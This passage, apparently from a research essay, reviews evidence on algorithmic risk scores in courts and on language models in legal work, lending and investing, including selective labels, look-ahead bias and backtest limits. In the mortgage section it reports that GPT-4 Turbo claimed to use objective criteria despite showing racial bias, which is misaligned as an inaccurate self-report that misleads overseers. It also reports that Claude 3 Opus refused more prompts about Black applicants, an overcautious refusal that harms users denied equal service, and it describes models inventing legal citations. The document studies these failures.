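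Such a study has to deal with selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the defendants a judge releases. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails 40. Twelve of the 60 (20%) are rearrested. An algorithm would have released 20 of the people the judge jailed. If those 20 are like the people the judge released, four of them would have been rearrested. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons that are missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and perhaps half of them would have been rearrested. The court's records are consistent with either number, because all 20 were in jail.

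Green and Chen avoided the problem by using only defendants whom courts had released. Their results therefore don't cover the defendants judges thought too risky to release, whom a more lenient algorithm would affect most.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases more or less at random to judges who differ in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 are rearrested. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 are rearrested. Using only what the court knew at the hearing, the algorithm selects the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 were rearrested, jailing all 100 would have left 800 people free and 130 rearrests, 20 fewer than under the strict judge. Every number in this comparison is observable because all 900 were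 released.

The method can test an algorithm that jails more people than a lenient judge does, but not one that releases people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also assumes that the algorithm makes the decision, whereas in most courts the algorithm only advises the judge.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of pretrial decisions. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. These figures come from a study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, which Green and Chen summarize. Green and Chen add that the scores had no effect on racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac, however, cite the same line of research as showing that disparities grew, largely because some regions used the scores more than others. Both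 could be true if judges treated black and white defendants in the same county alike, but judges in mostly white counties became more lenient.

Virginia introduced scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences, a score below a cutoff came with a recommendation for diversion, Virginia's term for a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences and reoffending before and after the change, using defendants ineligible for a score as a control group.

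The tool recommended diversion for defendants who scored below a cutoff, and judges diverted 44% of them. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges also diverted 16% of defendants with higher scores and would have diverted some of the low-scoring ones anyway. Comparing defendants just below and just above the cutoff gives a better measure, since the two groups were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

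The scores changed the sentences judges gave, but the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same because judges became harsher with people who had high scores and more lenient with those who had low ones. If the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In their main analysis, the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, though most of their other measures showed no clear change.

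Age seems to explain much of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in prison added only 9. Judges, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Had judges followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4.

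The judges may have known that young people reoffend more often, and been lenient because they thought them less to blame. A test that scores judges on how well they predict rearrest would still count this leniency as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies, including Kleinberg's, may therefore have overestimated both judges' errors and the benefits of correcting them.

They considered two other explanations. One was that prison makes people more likely to reoffend after release, which would cancel the benefit of locking up the riskiest. They found no sign of this over seven years. The other was that the tool predicted badly. They built an alternative, which explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, and concluded that future crime is hard to predict with any tool. Scores from both tools could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but judges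 may already have known most of the information in the scores.

### How the advice lost its influence

The recommendation affected sentences most in its first two years. After that, the difference between defendants on either side of the cutoff was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac think training and novelty may have drawn attention to the scores at first, or judges may have tried them and not found them useful.

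In Kenya, by contrast, clinicians paid more attention to the alerts after managers coached them. The two cases suggest that whether attention rises or falls depends on what the institution does after the launch. A vignette experiment usually takes place in one sitting, when the advice is new and everyone has just read the instructions, so it would have tested Virginia's judges when they were most attentive.

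Judges also vary widely around the average. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the score to going to psychics. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found a similar spread for pretrial scores. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

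Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened the sentencing gap between black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. But among the judges who responded most to the recommendations, sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because these judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. Reoffending did not fall in these judges' courts either, so low use of the tool does not fully explain its failure.

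Experiments that send vignettes to judges leave out prosecutors, who often settle the sentence with the defence. In Virginia, about 2% of felony convictions came from jury trials and 10% from trials before a judge alone. The rest were guilty pleas, and in many of these the prosecutor and the defence agreed on a sentence for the judge to approve. Officials at the state's sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that court staff were less likely to fill in a risk assessment when the plea already specified the sentence. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible for an assessment never received one, although some of them may not have been eligible.

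The most surprising result was that sentences for rape became about 24% shorter. The policy could have been expected to lengthen sentences for sex offenders, because a high score allowed judges to go above the usual range and a low score changed nothing in the guidelines. Several judges offered Stevenson and Doleac an explanation. The public may blame a lenient judge if the offender commits another serious crime, but a low score offers some protection because the judge can point to a second opinion. Virginia's judges need reappointment by the state legislature every eight years. They don't risk public blame when sentencing a fictional defendant, so a vignette would probably not have revealed this effect.

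The paper's journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), keeps the main conclusion that the scores changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The Virginia evidence is still weaker than a randomized trial because it relies on the assumption that eligible and ineligible defendants would have followed similar trends without the scores.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

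Dane County in Wisconsin ran such a trial. Its tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the person must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which releases them on a promise to return. For two and a half years, half of eligible defendants received an assessment at their first court appearance, according to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Court commissioners, whom the researchers call judges, made the decisions. They did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

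In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They could calculate the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The percentages below are calculated from their case counts.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
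| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing judges the recommendation brought roughly one decision in 18 into line with it. As in Virginia, the total hardly changed, because judges set cash bail for some people who would otherwise have been released on a signature and released about as many who would otherwise have had to pay.

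Did they choose better? Selective labels seem to make this impossible to answer, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomization solves the problem for the comparison between the two groups. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each:

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 750 | 750 |
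| Released and rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released and not rearrested | 600 | 620 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, roughly the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released. With the assessment, judges released 20 more of these people, so 20 fewer must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. They also released 20 fewer people who were later rearrested. The assessment therefore prevented 40 errors, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

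In the real data, the assessment made no significant difference to judges' error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. An earlier analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the assessment made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

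The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. They still found that it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing one person who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data do not settle the question. For new violent crimes, the judges were clearly better even if an unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. The tool was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

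They also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3 and asked it to act as a judge in Dane County. Llama 3 was harsher than the real judges too, and it made more errors overall. It is now an old model, and it received only the facts used for the risk assessment, not anything said at the hearing.

This is the opposite of the result in Green and Chen's experiment, where participants who simply followed the model did best. One likely reason is that the only extra information their participants had was race and gender, while a judge can also see the defendant, hear from the lawyers and consider the details of the arrest. Another difference is that Green and Chen's model gave a probability, whereas Dane County's formula turned probabilities into a recommendation, which requires deciding how much risk to accept. That limit could have been too low even if the tool predicted well.

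The trial has limits too. The same judges decided cases with and without the assessment, so they may have learned from it which facts matter and applied this in cases without it, which would make its effect look smaller. Cash bail also doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay it and go home. And the analysis that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 still used interim data, although Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) had already reported to the county on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

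### Language models on set legal tasks

Language models have a shorter record in legal work, and more of it comes from constructed cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Prompts designed to make it behave more like a judge had little success.

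This case had no agreed answer, unlike a medical vignette. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law strictly could conclude that GPT-4o did better than the judges. But the model would have been a poor guide for a lawyer who wants to know how a court will rule. The students' results are also a reason for caution about the many experiments that use law students because judges are hard to recruit.

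*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter. They worked with no AI, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a commercial tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. Both systems made the students considerably more productive and improved much of their work. Students using o1-preview also handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students without AI.

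In a law office, a senior lawyer might catch the invented material or trust the junior to have checked. The time saved might go to more clients or to longer documents for the same clients. A set task ends when the student hands in the work, so it cannot show which of these happens.

### Invented cases and real filings

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised that looking up sources prevents invented citations. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but each still gave false or wrongly sourced information in 17% to 33% of its answers.

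The count includes answers that cite a real case for a claim the case does not support. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find that the case exists and has to read it to find the error. Busy lawyers may not read it, much as clinicians may accept a citation without opening it.

A law office should not expect the same error rates, because the researchers wrote the questions to cover a range of difficulties and based some on a false premise, such as asking why a judge dissented in a case where that judge had joined the majority. An office that mostly asks about settled points of law would probably see fewer errors, and one that works in a fast-changing area might see more. The vendors have also updated their products since the study.

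Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Chien and Kim (2024), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave legal aid workers access to AI tools in their normal jobs for up to two months. Most said that the tools made them more productive. Participants randomly assigned to receive extra support, including examples of how to use the tools, reported better results. Like the effect of coaching in Kenya, this suggests that the same software can be more useful in an office that helps people use it. But these are the workers' own reports, and they don't show whether clients kept their homes or won their benefits. The health workers in Nigeria also felt that the model had helped them, although the physicians on site saw little improvement.

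The public mostly learns of these failures through court decisions. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fabricated citation. In each case a person failed as well as a model, because someone filed the document without checking it. The database shows that such failures happen in real courts, which a test on constructed questions could not establish.

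The database does not provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If it held 1,000 cases and people had prepared 100,000 filings with AI, courts would have noticed a fabrication in one filing in 100. If people had prepared ten million, the rate would be one in 10,000.

The number of failures is also uncertain. A fabricated citation enters the database only if the judge or the other side looks it up, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If a dispute settles early, its fabricated citations may never be recorded. Some courts probably check more carefully than others, and people without a lawyer may be less able to spot a false citation from the other side. If the count doubles in a year, the tools may have become worse, twice as many people may have used them, or judges may have started checking. To find the rate,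 someone would have to take a random sample of filings, establish which ones were prepared with AI, and check every citation in those.

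## Lending and investing: does a test on the past hold in the future?

Share prices for every trading day in the past 20 years are publicly available, and lenders record every late payment. Researchers in finance can therefore test a model against real outcomes without waiting for a trial. But these past outcomes may have been in a language model's training data, and a rule that would have made money in 2015 may lose money today.

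### Advice for invented investors

Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, asked GPT-4 to suggest portfolios for four invented investors. According to a summary by Steve LeCompte, two were 30 years old and would invest for 40 years, and two were 60 and would invest for five. One person in each pair tolerated high risk and the other did not. For comparison, they gave the same profiles to an established American firm's robo-adviser, an automated investment service.

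There is no agreed correct portfolio for a given investor, but the researchers could check whether the advice changed when it should. GPT-4's portfolios reflected the investors' tolerance for risk. They hardly changed with the time horizon, although someone who needs the money in five years has much less time to recover from a crash than a long-term investor. They were also weighted towards domestic shares, a tendency known as home bias.

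The researchers then calculated how the portfolios would have performed in the past. They used the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility of the returns:

$$S = \frac{\bar{R} - R_f}{\sigma}$$

CXO Advisory's *GPT-4 as Financial Advisor* reports that GPT-4's portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than the robo-adviser's for all four investors between December 2016 and May 2023. Fieberg and colleagues themselves call the performance "on par".

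This is weak evidence about the future. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included information on 58 of the 78 months in the test. American shares also did better than most others in those years, so the home bias probably raised the score. The test left out investors who wanted sustainable funds because the funds that GPT-4 suggested were too new to have a track record.

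Real savers don't describe themselves as neatly as these profiles do. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated the lifetime outcomes of people who followed the advice. The simulation uses what people actually tell the model, but it assumes they do everything the model recommends. A real saver might follow only half the advice, or sell everything in a crash.

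*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026) also uses invented investors. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each profile in the same set. The researchers varied the profiles systematically, so they could see which details changed the recommendation, but not which recommendation would have left a client better off.

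### Real clients of automated advisers

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied real investors who adopted a robo-adviser that took account of what they already owned. Investors who had held too few different stocks bought a wider range, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who were already well diversified saw no change in performance, according to Butt's (2019) digest of the study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)*.

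The value of the advice therefore depended on what the client already owned. Fieberg's four profiles varied in age, investment horizon and risk tolerance but not in existing holdings, so a test using them could not have detected this dependence.

Adopters also became less prone to several common mistakes, such as chasing trends and selling winning shares too early while holding on to losing ones. But they had chosen to adopt the tool, and they tended to trade more and have more money than other clients, so their results may not hold for people who would never have signed up. The tool was a portfolio optimiser, and a chatbot might affect people differently.

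*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a more recent field experiment, compared two kinds of investment advice at a large European savings bank. Some customers received advice from an AI system alone, and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially if the investment was risky. A test that scored only the quality of the advice would have rated the two services about the same.

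Financial advice lacks a proper record study, in which a model would read the files of real past clients. Fieberg's backtest used real returns but fictional clients. There also seems to be no field trial that follows chatbot users' savings for the years it would take to see whether they retire with more money.

### Changing one detail on a mortgage application

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used real loan applications but varied the applicants' details, as in a vignette study. They made six versions of each of 1,000 American mortgage applications from 2022, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

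In other experiments, the researchers removed the line about race and gave the applicant a name that most people associate with one race, or a home in the city with the largest or smallest share of Black residents in the state. They also tried adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision".

| What the prompt contained | Approval rate for Black applicants compared with white | Interest rate for Black applicants compared with white |
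|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Stated race and the "no bias" instruction | No clear difference | 0.14 points higher |
| Name only | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City only | No clear difference | 0.06 points higher |

Describing an applicant as Black in the prompt reduced the chance of approval as much as taking about 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The effect was larger for applicants with low scores. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether it would discriminate, the response was that it relied on objective criteria.

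Altered applications are good evidence that a model discriminates by race. The two versions of an application have the same income, debts and property, so only the racial label can explain a consistent difference in the advice. Ordinary loan records provide weaker evidence. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study of real applications, found that measured risk explained most of the racial differences in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least some of it due to risk factors that the researchers could not see directly.

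However, the size of the effect in the experiment does not apply to a bank. American lenders are not allowed to use race in their decisions, so a bank's prompt would not normally state it. The results for names and cities are closer to real use, but these can also suggest wealth, for example, as well as race.

The results also varied among the eight models tested. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, so its approvals could not show a disparity, but it still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one. An evaluator has to decide whether a refusal counts as caution or as worse service.

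The "no bias" instruction may not work outside the experiment either. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, a similar instruction stopped preventing bias once the prompt contained realistic details about the company. The wording mattered even within Bowen's experiment, where an instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed about 70% of the gap in approvals and 30% of the gap in interest rates, less than the simpler "no bias" instruction did.

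### Why an altered application cannot default

Suppose an applicant with a credit score of 760 got a mortgage and repaid it. Researchers then change the score to 640 in the prompt, and the model recommends refusing the loan. The repayment does not show that the model was wrong, nor would a default have shown that it was right, because the person described in the prompt never existed.

Bowen and colleagues compared the model's advice with real outcomes in a separate sample of 1,000 loans for which they could find the true credit score and the later payments. They didn't tell the model the borrower's race. The interest rates it suggested were close to those of real lenders, and borrowers for whom it suggested higher rates were more likely to fall behind. That held even after the researchers accounted for the rate the lender had charged, so the model's suggestion contained some information about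 risk that the lender's rate did not.

This sample includes only approved loans, so it can't show whether the model would have been right to lend to applicants whom lenders turned away. This is known as the selective labels problem.

In the same records, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, and real lenders charged them similar interest rates once the researchers had accounted for credit risk. When the prompt included race, the model suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers of the same credit quality. These higher rates therefore do not appear to reflect an accurate prediction of risk, at least among people whom lenders had approved.

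### Letting lenders adjust the model's recommendation

The best-known field experiment on lenders' use of a model involved companies that supply goods and let their business customers pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders. A credit information company, Credit2B, used a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each of the lenders' customers. At the end of November 2018, about half the lenders, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

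The lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for the other firms. The lenders seem to have helped where they had information that was unavailable to the model.

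When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. Their decisions would look like mistakes in a test that counted only late payments, much as the leniency of Virginia's judges towards young defendants would count against them in a test based on rearrest.

The experiment ended after three months, too early to show long-run losses. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the study compares lenders with more and less discretion rather than people with a machine. Costello serves on Credit2B's advisory board.

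A randomized experiment in car lending seems to show the opposite. *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. Their disadvantage was greatest where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

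These results are compatible if people help when they have extra information and do harm when they have poor incentives. Credit2B's lenders traded with their customers and often knew them, while a car-loan underwriter may know little beyond the application. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the records of a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the AI system's recommendations when decisions drew on "soft" information, such as impressions from a conversation, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's.

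In a field experiment that Tian Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI system's recommendations. Coaching had a similar effect on clinicians in Kenya, although it led them to act on the advice more often.

Bowen and colleagues tested general language models, while the field experiments in lending tested systems built for credit decisions, so comparing their results cannot show the gap between test and field performance. Measuring that gap would take a field trial of a language model in lending, and there does not seem to be one.

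### When the model has read about the future

Investing has few vignettes with an agreed answer, because nobody knows what a share price will do next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives an exception. A headline reports only that Google will publish its earnings for the third quarter of 2019 the next day. A model asked how this should affect the share price ought to call the news neutral.

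But the training text of a model trained up to 2021 may include reports that those earnings were poor, so the model may classify the news as bad. A backtest using that output would sell Google shares the day before the results came out, and the model would appear to have predicted them. This is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define the problem formally. Let $Q_t$ be a question about date $t$, $\theta$ the parameters of the real model, and $\theta_t$ the parameters it would have had if its training data had stopped at $t$. If $\delta$ is the answer that a model gives, look-ahead bias is present when

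$$\delta_{\theta}(Q_t) \neq \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t)$$

When a model correctly "forecasts" the past, a researcher sees only its answer and can't tell from that whether it came from skill or memory. The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. A model asked about the tone of a 2007 article on house prices may call it negative because of the 2008 crash, although a reader at the time would have found it optimistic.

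One obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, had no visible effect when it was tested. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and to say whether American economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. In the quarters after its training data really ended, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. That drop is too large to ignore, although the 40% is a rough figure based on only a few quarters.

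### Hiding the company's name

Another remedy is to hide company names. Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge more than 300,000 headlines and simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad. They then repeated the test with each company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". If the returns came from the model's memory of what had happened to each company, hiding the names should have reduced them.

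In the years up to September 2021, which the training data covered, returns rose instead. The average daily return rose from 0.25% to 0.31% with headlines from the web, and from 0.11% to 0.14% with Reuters headlines about large companies. Only the second increase was statistically significant. These figures ignore trading costs, and the researchers did not intend the strategy for real use.

Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge of a company distracted the model from the headline, and that this hurt its predictions more than look-ahead bias helped them. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad for Allergan's shares, which rose 6%. With Allergan's name hidden, it rated the news as good. The deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%, so the model's first answer may have been correct for that later period instead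 of the one being tested.

However, a company can sometimes be identified even when its name is hidden. One altered headline in the study said the game "Halo Infinite" would not come out with the new "Blahblahblah", which anyone familiar with video games would recognise as Microsoft's Xbox. If the model recognised the company in both the original and altered headlines, look-ahead bias would have raised the returns from both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

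Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their earnings. GPT-4o, a newer model, still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the year and quarter of the call, from remarks about production delays and a growing backlog of orders.

Some newer tests try to detect the bias without removing it. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev change only the date in the prompt. If the forecast changes too, the model may be drawing on what it has read about that period. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also aims to diagnose the bias, because masking and instructions have failed to prevent it. A clean result is only mildly reassuring, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a different prompt might still bring out what the model has memorised.

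The most reliable solution is to test the model on events that happened after its training data ended. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this live, asking models to estimate economic statistics before the official figures come out. Researchers can also train models only on text from before a chosen date.

Live evaluation takes time, and a bank may have to start again when it changes models. If it tests a model on 2025 and then replaces it with one trained on text up to 2026, the new model's training data may cover the whole test period. Researchers can also be mistaken about when a model's training data ends. Bowen and colleagues chose mortgages from 2022 because they believed the models' training data ended earlier, but OpenAI gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the version of GPT-4 Turbo they used. This matters little for their comparison of Black and white applicants,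 since the model had the same training data in both cases, but it is a reason for more caution about their finding that the model's suggestions predicted late payments.

### Short tests on famous shares

Many backtests of trading systems built on language models are very small. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list studies that tested TradingAgents on three shares for three months and FinMem on five shares for six months. The shares were often well-known winners such as Tesla and Amazon. Choosing them introduces survivorship bias, because a researcher today already knows that these companies survived and grew, while an investor in 2005 could have picked a company that later went bankrupt.

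Repeated testing is another problem. If a researcher tries 20 rules that have no real value, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one looks successful is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

assuming that the rules are independent. A reader who sees only the successful rule has no way of knowing about the other 19.

Li and colleagues first reran FinMem on four of the shares from its original test, over the same period, October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows total returns over those six months.

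| | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as originally reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% |
| Buying the share and holding it | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% |

The results depended heavily on which model ran the system, and the larger model did worse on three of the four shares. On Netflix, even the original figure was lower than the return from holding the share.

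The researchers then built a larger test, FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. At regular intervals, a fixed rule chose which shares to trade, so nobody could pick winners in hindsight. The table shows the average annual return, with the Sharpe ratio in brackets.

| How the rule picked shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
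| At random (91 shares in all) | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Strong recent returns (84 shares) | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent, another system built on a language model, earned the highest return of any strategy when the rule picked shares that had recently risen. But it took much more risk for each unit of return, so whether it beat the market depends on whether the measure accounts for risk. Li and colleagues conclude that neither system showed real skill, which goes slightly too far for FinAgent. Its estimated return beyond what its market exposure would explain was 6.6% a year, and the data were too noisy to show whether the true figure differed from zero.

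The poor results are more convincing because look-ahead bias would tend to improve them. The models' training data could have covered almost the whole test period, yet the systems still did worse than buying and holding on most measures. But the models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and newer ones might trade better.

Li and colleagues also report that the systems were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. In bear markets, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was −0.97, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. The paper defines a bear market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by at least 20%. By that rule, 2008 appears to be the only bear year in the test, since the index fell slightly less than 20% in 2022. One financial crisis is not enough to show how the systems behave in bad years generally.

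### Do good backtests predict good results?

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared how 888 trading strategies performed in backtests with how they performed on at least six months of market data from after each strategy was finished. Users of the platform Quantopian had written the strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratios, so it was almost useless for choosing between strategies.

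The more often an author had backtested a strategy, the more its performance tended to fall afterwards. This is what we would expect if authors kept adjusting their rules until the rules fitted chance patterns in past data. Volatility and the largest loss from a previous peak were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio. An investor could therefore learn something from a backtest about a strategy's risk, even if they learned little about its returns.

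These strategies were not language models, and the later results were still simulated. Live tests remove look-ahead bias and the temptation to adjust the rules afterwards. LiveTradeBench (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage simulated portfolios of American shares and prediction-market contracts at live prices for 50 days. Models that ranked highly on a popular leaderboard for general ability did not necessarily trade better.

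In October 2025, Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max came first, and four of the six, including GPT-5, lost money.

Neither test lasted long enough to separate skill from luck. If a strategy's returns are independent from day to day, the standard error of its annual Sharpe ratio after $T$ years is roughly

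$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a year, which gives the Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 2.2. Holding shares for the long term had a Sharpe ratio between 0.3 and 0.7 in Li's tests, so even a model with a ratio several times as high could easily finish behind one with no skill. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years for its expected result to be two standard errors above zero, and its owner would probably have replaced the model by then.

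### Other investors use the same strategy

An investment model can become less profitable as more people use it, because their trades move prices. Medicine doesn't have this problem, since correctly diagnosing one case of appendicitis does not make the next harder to recognise. Suppose a share costs $100 and a model estimates from a news report that it is worth $102. The first investor to use the model can make $2. If hundreds of investors use similar models, their purchases may push the price to $101.90 before most of them have bought, and trading costs could easily exceed the remaining ten cents. The model's estimate would be as accurate as before, but most of these investors would gain almost nothing by using it.

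McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured such a decline. They followed 97 characteristics of companies that earlier papers had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the original study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop puts an upper limit on how much of the original results was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop mainly to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

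In pairs trading, for example, an investor finds two shares that usually move together, waits until their prices diverge, then buys the cheaper one and bets against the other. Li and colleagues cite an early study that tested the strategy on 40 years of daily prices, and a later one that extended the data to 48 years and found that profits had declined.

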